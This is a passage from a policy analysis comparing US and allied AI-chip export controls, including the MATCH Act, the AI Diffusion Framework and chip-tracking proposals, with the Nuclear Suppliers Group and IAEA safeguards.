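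### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress now want to attach deadlines to the threat. In April 2026 they introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As introduced, the bill would give officials 60 days to list the equipment that China and a few other "countries of concern" cannot make in volume at comparable quality. The list would have to include every immersion DUV machine. Meanwhile, diplomats would ask the allies that make such equipment not to sell it to those countries, and to deny both equipment and servicing to advanced-chip factories there. Existing foreign-owned factories would be exempt.

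On day 150, officials would either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had complied or name those that had not. If they named a country, the Commerce Department would have to impose US controls directly. Officials could delay this once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards compliance. They could lift the controls when the ally complied and would have to restore them if it later weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

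The sponsors want American and allied firms to face the same restrictions. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill would apply controls "uniformly" in the interests of collective security. American toolmakers have a fair complaint, since they have had to withdraw staff from Chinese factories where their competitors' engineers can still work. Supporters also see servicing as a weak point for China, because DUV machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, expects that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

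The Dutch government objects more to being compelled than to the controls themselves. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill goes "way too far" and that he would ask the US administration not to enforce it if Congress passed it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Šefčovič also said that European controls had "no leakage". This is hard to reconcile with the gaps that Wolf listed, unless Šefčovič meant only that European firms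 follow European rules.

The objection is partly financial. Benson and Lexi Linafelter note in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a critique of the bill, that ASML earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025. They expect Chinese retaliation to hit both European producers and the United States. When the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, partly under American pressure, China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

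Benson and Linafelter are less convincing when they write that Japan and the Netherlands cannot legally control goods that are not on the Wassenaar list. Both countries did so in 2023. The Dutch relied on an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets member states restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan used a law from 1949. Neither had to wait for Russia to agree to a change in the list. Whether they go further, and how quickly, depends on their willingness rather than their legal powers.

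Experience in 2023 suggests that 150 days is tight. Japan's rules took effect just under six months after the January agreement and the Dutch rules a little over seven, even though both governments had already agreed to act. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met it with the 90-day extension. Benson and Linafelter add that the Commerce Department's export control bureau has lost many of its experienced negotiators and has cut back its staff's contacts with foreign governments. A short deadline and few negotiators make the unilateral outcome more likely.

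The bill's main House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, seemed to accept some of this in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have allowed 240 days, with a possible 60 more. It would also have replaced the flat refusal of licences with a presumption of refusal, and the ban on servicing with a licence requirement.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December the negotiators had kept the shorter deadline but softened the rule on servicing, so that ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted tools in China. Faisal also reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after export. Congress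 had not yet passed the package. The White House opposed the three bills in August, Semafor reported. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. That is plausible, but Congress dropped a similar chip measure from last year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

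In June 2026, the month Sjoerdsma went to Washington to argue against the MATCH Act, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a pact the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its members cooperate on securing supplies of minerals, energy, chips and data-centre equipment, and on investing in them together. Members say they also want to protect sensitive technology, but the pact has no list of controlled goods and no procedure for refused sales, and joining it did not commit the Dutch to refuse any sales to China.

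### Do the suppliers want the same thing?

The nuclear suppliers had a purpose that most of the world could accept. Nearly every state has joined the NPT, including most of the NSG's customers, and the Soviet Union helped write the 1975 guidelines because it did not want more nuclear powers. The treaty also offered buyers peaceful technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. By contrast, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, described the aim of the chip controls in December 2023 by saying of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up." China cannot join a group with that aim, and it could not satisfy the group by making promises or accepting inspections.

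In this respect the chip group resembles CoCom more than the NSG. But every ally in CoCom could veto the others' sales, while under the MATCH Act only the United States would have a veto.

The NSG, now broad and settled, began as a secret group of seven governments that had not agreed on full-scope safeguards, which later became its central rule. By that standard, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands are arguably not doing badly, even though their understanding is unpublished and they disagree over servicing chipmaking equipment. The Dutch have also tightened their rules several times since 2023, a bigger shift than France made toward full-scope safeguards in the 1970s.

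This answers the complaint that the chip group is too small and informal to matter, but it doesn't settle whether the members share a purpose. France disliked the NPT but still cancelled its reprocessing plant for Pakistan because it did not want Pakistan to have the bomb. The Dutch government has justified its chip rules by citing public security. That gives it a reason to keep the best chipmaking machines from China's military, but a weaker reason to keep the whole Chinese chip industry behind America's. A group focused on China's military could probably hold together, though it would control fewer items than Congress wants. If Washington insists on holding back the whole industry, it will have to keep pressing its allies to cooperate.

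Chip suppliers can leave China out of their group for now, whereas the nuclear suppliers of 1975 had to include the Soviet Union. Benson and Linafelter estimate that China's own production meets only about 1 per cent of its need for lithography equipment. But in December 2025 the Chinese government told chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, and each new foreign restriction gives those chipmakers another reason to comply.

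## What buyers must accept: safeguards, country tiers and verification

The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes its conditions of supply, so a government that wants to buy a reactor can look up in advance what it will have to promise. There is no equivalent for a government whose companies want 50,000 AI chips, and the US terms have changed several times since January 2025.

For goods on the trigger list, the buyer's government must accept full-scope safeguards. It must also make the promises that suppliers agreed on in the 1970s, to use the goods peacefully and protect them from theft. If it later wants to transfer the goods to another country, that country must make the same promises, and for the most sensitive items the original supplier must also agree.

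For decades, the members relied on "restraint" when exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2011) revised its guidelines to add specific conditions. The buyer must belong to the NPT, face no unresolved finding of a serious safeguards breach, apply effective export controls of its own and accept permanent safeguards on the plant.

### What an inspector can verify

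Nuclear safeguards are largely bookkeeping. Under the standard agreement that the IAEA signs with NPT members, each plant keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, receives 200 and ships 300. It should have 400 left. If inspectors find only 370, the missing 30 kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

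IAEA inspectors seal containers and install cameras so that they don't have to count again what nobody has touched. The standard safeguards agreement also directs the agency to use random sampling and to concentrate on material someone could readily use to make a weapon.

The method has known weaknesses. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. The accounts also leave out any plant the state hasn't declared, which is how Iraq was able to advance its weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but states can decline to sign it. Inspectors also don't guard the material, and the IAEA itself has stressed that safeguards alone can't protect it from terrorists.

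Still, suppliers can rely on the system, partly because they don't have to run it themselves. Belgium can sell a component to a country where it has no inspectors and little intelligence. The buyer's agreement is with the IAEA, which most buyers and sellers belong to, and inspections continue long after the sale. If inspectors find a problem, every supplier can learn of it, and the IAEA's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

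### India's exemption and Pakistan's reactors

India has never joined the NPT and has nuclear weapons, so it could not meet the full-scope condition. On 6 September 2008 the NSG, then 45 governments, set the condition aside for India by consensus. China took part, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

In return, India offered to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol. It would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) records that India would also align its export controls with the group's, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Members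 could then sell to India's inspected civilian programme. India's plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors in that programme.

Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's industry, and that India had not passed its technology to others. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Singh (2008), India's prime minister, welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime" and said the trade would help India grow sustainably. *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008) reported that leaders in Washington, Paris, London and Moscow called the decision historic. Reactor makers in three of those four countries hoped to sell to India.

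Critics pointed out that India was short of uranium, and that importing fuel for its power stations could let it keep more of its own for bombs. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom said the waiver violated the NPT and accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had objected. The legal charge is hard to sustain on Article III.2 alone, since that article requires safeguards only on the material involved in a sale, and the suppliers had added the full-scope condition themselves. The complaint about fairness is stronger, because India got much of the same trade as countries that had renounced nuclear weapons and opened every plant to inspectors, though it had done neither. The objectors had also wanted sales to stop automatically if India tested another bomb, but the waiver provides only for the members to consult.

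India applied to join the group in 2016, and Pakistan applied days later. China, which had not blocked the waiver, insisted that members belong to the NPT and that the group agree on common criteria for all outsiders before considering any of them. India is still not a member. China's position is consistent with the treaty, and it also suits Pakistan, China's ally and India's rival.

China has been less strict about its own sales to Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT. It had built one power reactor at Chashma and agreed to build a second before it joined the NSG in 2004. The guidelines let a new member honour contracts it signed before joining, so China could defend those two sales. It then supplied two more reactors at Chashma, which started up in 2016 and 2017, and two much larger ones near Karachi, which followed in 2021 and 2022. Work on a fifth Chashma reactor began in late 2024.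 China said that earlier agreements with Pakistan covered the later sales. The United States replied that China had not disclosed them when it joined and would need an exemption like India's. China continued building after other members asked questions at the group's meetings.

In both cases, a powerful supplier got the sale it wanted, with or without the group's permission. The full-scope condition failed, but the older requirement for safeguards on each sale survived, and the IAEA inspects the Chinese reactors in Pakistan and the civilian ones in India.

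### The cartel complaint

Critics have called the NSG a discriminatory cartel since the 1970s. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, object that the NSG, which most of them don't belong to, has added conditions that aren't in the NPT. They want all NPT members to negotiate export rules together.

NSG members answer that refusals are rare, that the rules are public, and that common conditions make trade easier because no government would sell a reactor without some assurances. They can also point out that Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Mexico have joined. This is a fair answer to the charge that the group stifles trade, but it doesn't address the objection about who writes the rules, and the India waiver strengthened that objection.

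### Three groups of countries

A chip regime would face a harsher version of the same complaint, as the United States discovered in January 2025. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a worldwide licensing system, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could get chips with few limits. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none. Every other country fell into a middle group with national quotas.

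The framework set its limits in TPP. Dividing them by the H100's 15,824 gives a rough count of chips:

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Basic national quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

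Small orders did not count against the quota. To install more chips, a company could seek approval for its data centres by meeting standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting and by reporting regularly on its chips. A government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said the aim was to give access to companies and countries willing to accept such measures, which sounds like a condition of supply.

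But a place in the top group, the most valuable status, depended on how the United States judged each country. Poland and Portugal belong to both NATO and the NSG, but the framework put them in the middle group with Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, and it gave them no fixed set of commitments they could make to move up. By contrast, any state without nuclear weapons can join the NPT and sign a safeguards agreement, including states that Washington dislikes. The contrast isn't perfect, because nuclear suppliers can still refuse a particular sale and they bent the rules for India, a friendly state, but an NPT member does know what the NSG expects of it.

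The framework never operated as planned. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department had drafted a new global licensing rule by March 2026 but later withdrew the draft. In June 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the framework still had no replacement.

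Washington turned to country-specific rules instead. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment. In mid-November the bureau began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule formally removed most of the old framework. The rule also exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. A data centre in Malaysia with an American parent company can therefore avoid a licence requirement that still applies to a Malaysian competitor with equally good security.

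Some of the new terms have little to do with security. When President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, he said the United States would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security did attach controls to these sales, such as screening of remote users, but the government's share of the proceeds gives it a reason to approve more sales.

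### Who would inspect the chips?

No international body counts AI chips. Nvidia sells most of them to computer makers. Those companies sell servers to data centres and cloud companies, which may rent them to someone else. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the diversion happened further down the supply chain and called knowing the end users "a real problem".

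The closest equivalent to an IAEA inspection would be a visit to the data centre, where inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 500 of 10,000 chips are missing, a random check of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^60). If only 10 are missing, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, but 10 chips are too few to train a leading model.

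Inspections work only if inspectors can tell a real server from a fake. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. A visit also shows only what is there that day, and an operator who knows the date can prepare for it.

Location verification would replace some of the visits. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a signature that only that chip can produce. The server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

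Maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can't appear closer than it is. The method is weaker near China's borders, and it fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key. If a chip stops replying, officials would know there was a problem, but the chip might be in Shenzhen, broken or unplugged, so someone would still need to go and look.

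The Chip Security Act would make some check of this kind compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Negotiators plan to attach it to the defence bill along with the MATCH Act. The March text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose location checks, but periodic audits or legal attestations could also satisfy the law. Exporters would have to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not reached a prohibited user.

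Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims legal expertise but makes two good points about the Act's text. The "periodic" audits needn't be random or at short notice, unlike some nuclear inspections. Stronger mechanisms could also take four years to arrive, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to decide whether to require them. Several generations of chips could ship in that time.

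The feasibility of tracking chips looks like the smaller problem. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Huang has since told senators that Nvidia has deployed a system, Fleet Intelligence, to help verify where chips are, but that some customers and countries might not accept it. Smugglers can decline a voluntary tracker, so it is unlikely to catch them.

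The bill would also leave much of the checking to exporters. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of ten more employees, mostly to write rules, handle licences and prepare reports. For nuclear safeguards, the IAEA has a few hundred inspectors, who do not work for the companies that sell reactors.

Neither visits nor location checks would reveal remote use, because the chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are where they should be. The November rule addresses this by requiring a licence for chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. At 40 per cent efficiency, 760 H100s would need about two years to match the estimated computation that trained GPT-4, so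 the limit constrains the training of large models, but it constrains the use of finished models much less. The rule adds up chips across linked data centres, but a customer could rent from several unconnected ones or through a front company. Detecting that requires examining the cloud companies' customer records.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the proposal closest to the nuclear model, a "Secure Chips Agreement". Supplier countries would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to states that regulate the training of the most powerful models and let a new International AI Agency check that they do. The suppliers would begin with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity and recorded every transfer. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start it. Random audits would follow, and if a chip had disappeared,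 the last registered holder would be responsible. Later chips would have built-in security features, such as location checks.

A registry like this would make large-scale smuggling harder to hide, because each missing chip could be traced to a named company. The registry would not help find chips that left before it began or chips that Huawei makes. Belfield would have cloud companies report large foreign computing jobs to cover remote use. Auditors could also send coded challenges to random chips to learn whether they were busy, without learning what they were computing.

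Unlike the US tiers, the agreement would give buyers specific commitments to make and a way to regain access if they had lost it. Buyers would have a continuing reason to comply, since chips go out of date within a few years and need replacing. Belfield admits that importers such as the Emirates might resent the hierarchy, as many states resent the NPT's. He also expects the agency would probably start as a club of US allies, without China. That would make it a much weaker counterpart to the IAEA, whose members include China, Russia and Iran, because buyers not aligned with the US would have little reason to treat the club's inspectors as neutral.

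Inspectors at a nuclear plant can weigh the material to check that it is all still there, and chip inspectors could similarly count the chips. But whether a training run on those chips was safe is a matter of judgement, and governments have not yet agreed on how to make it.
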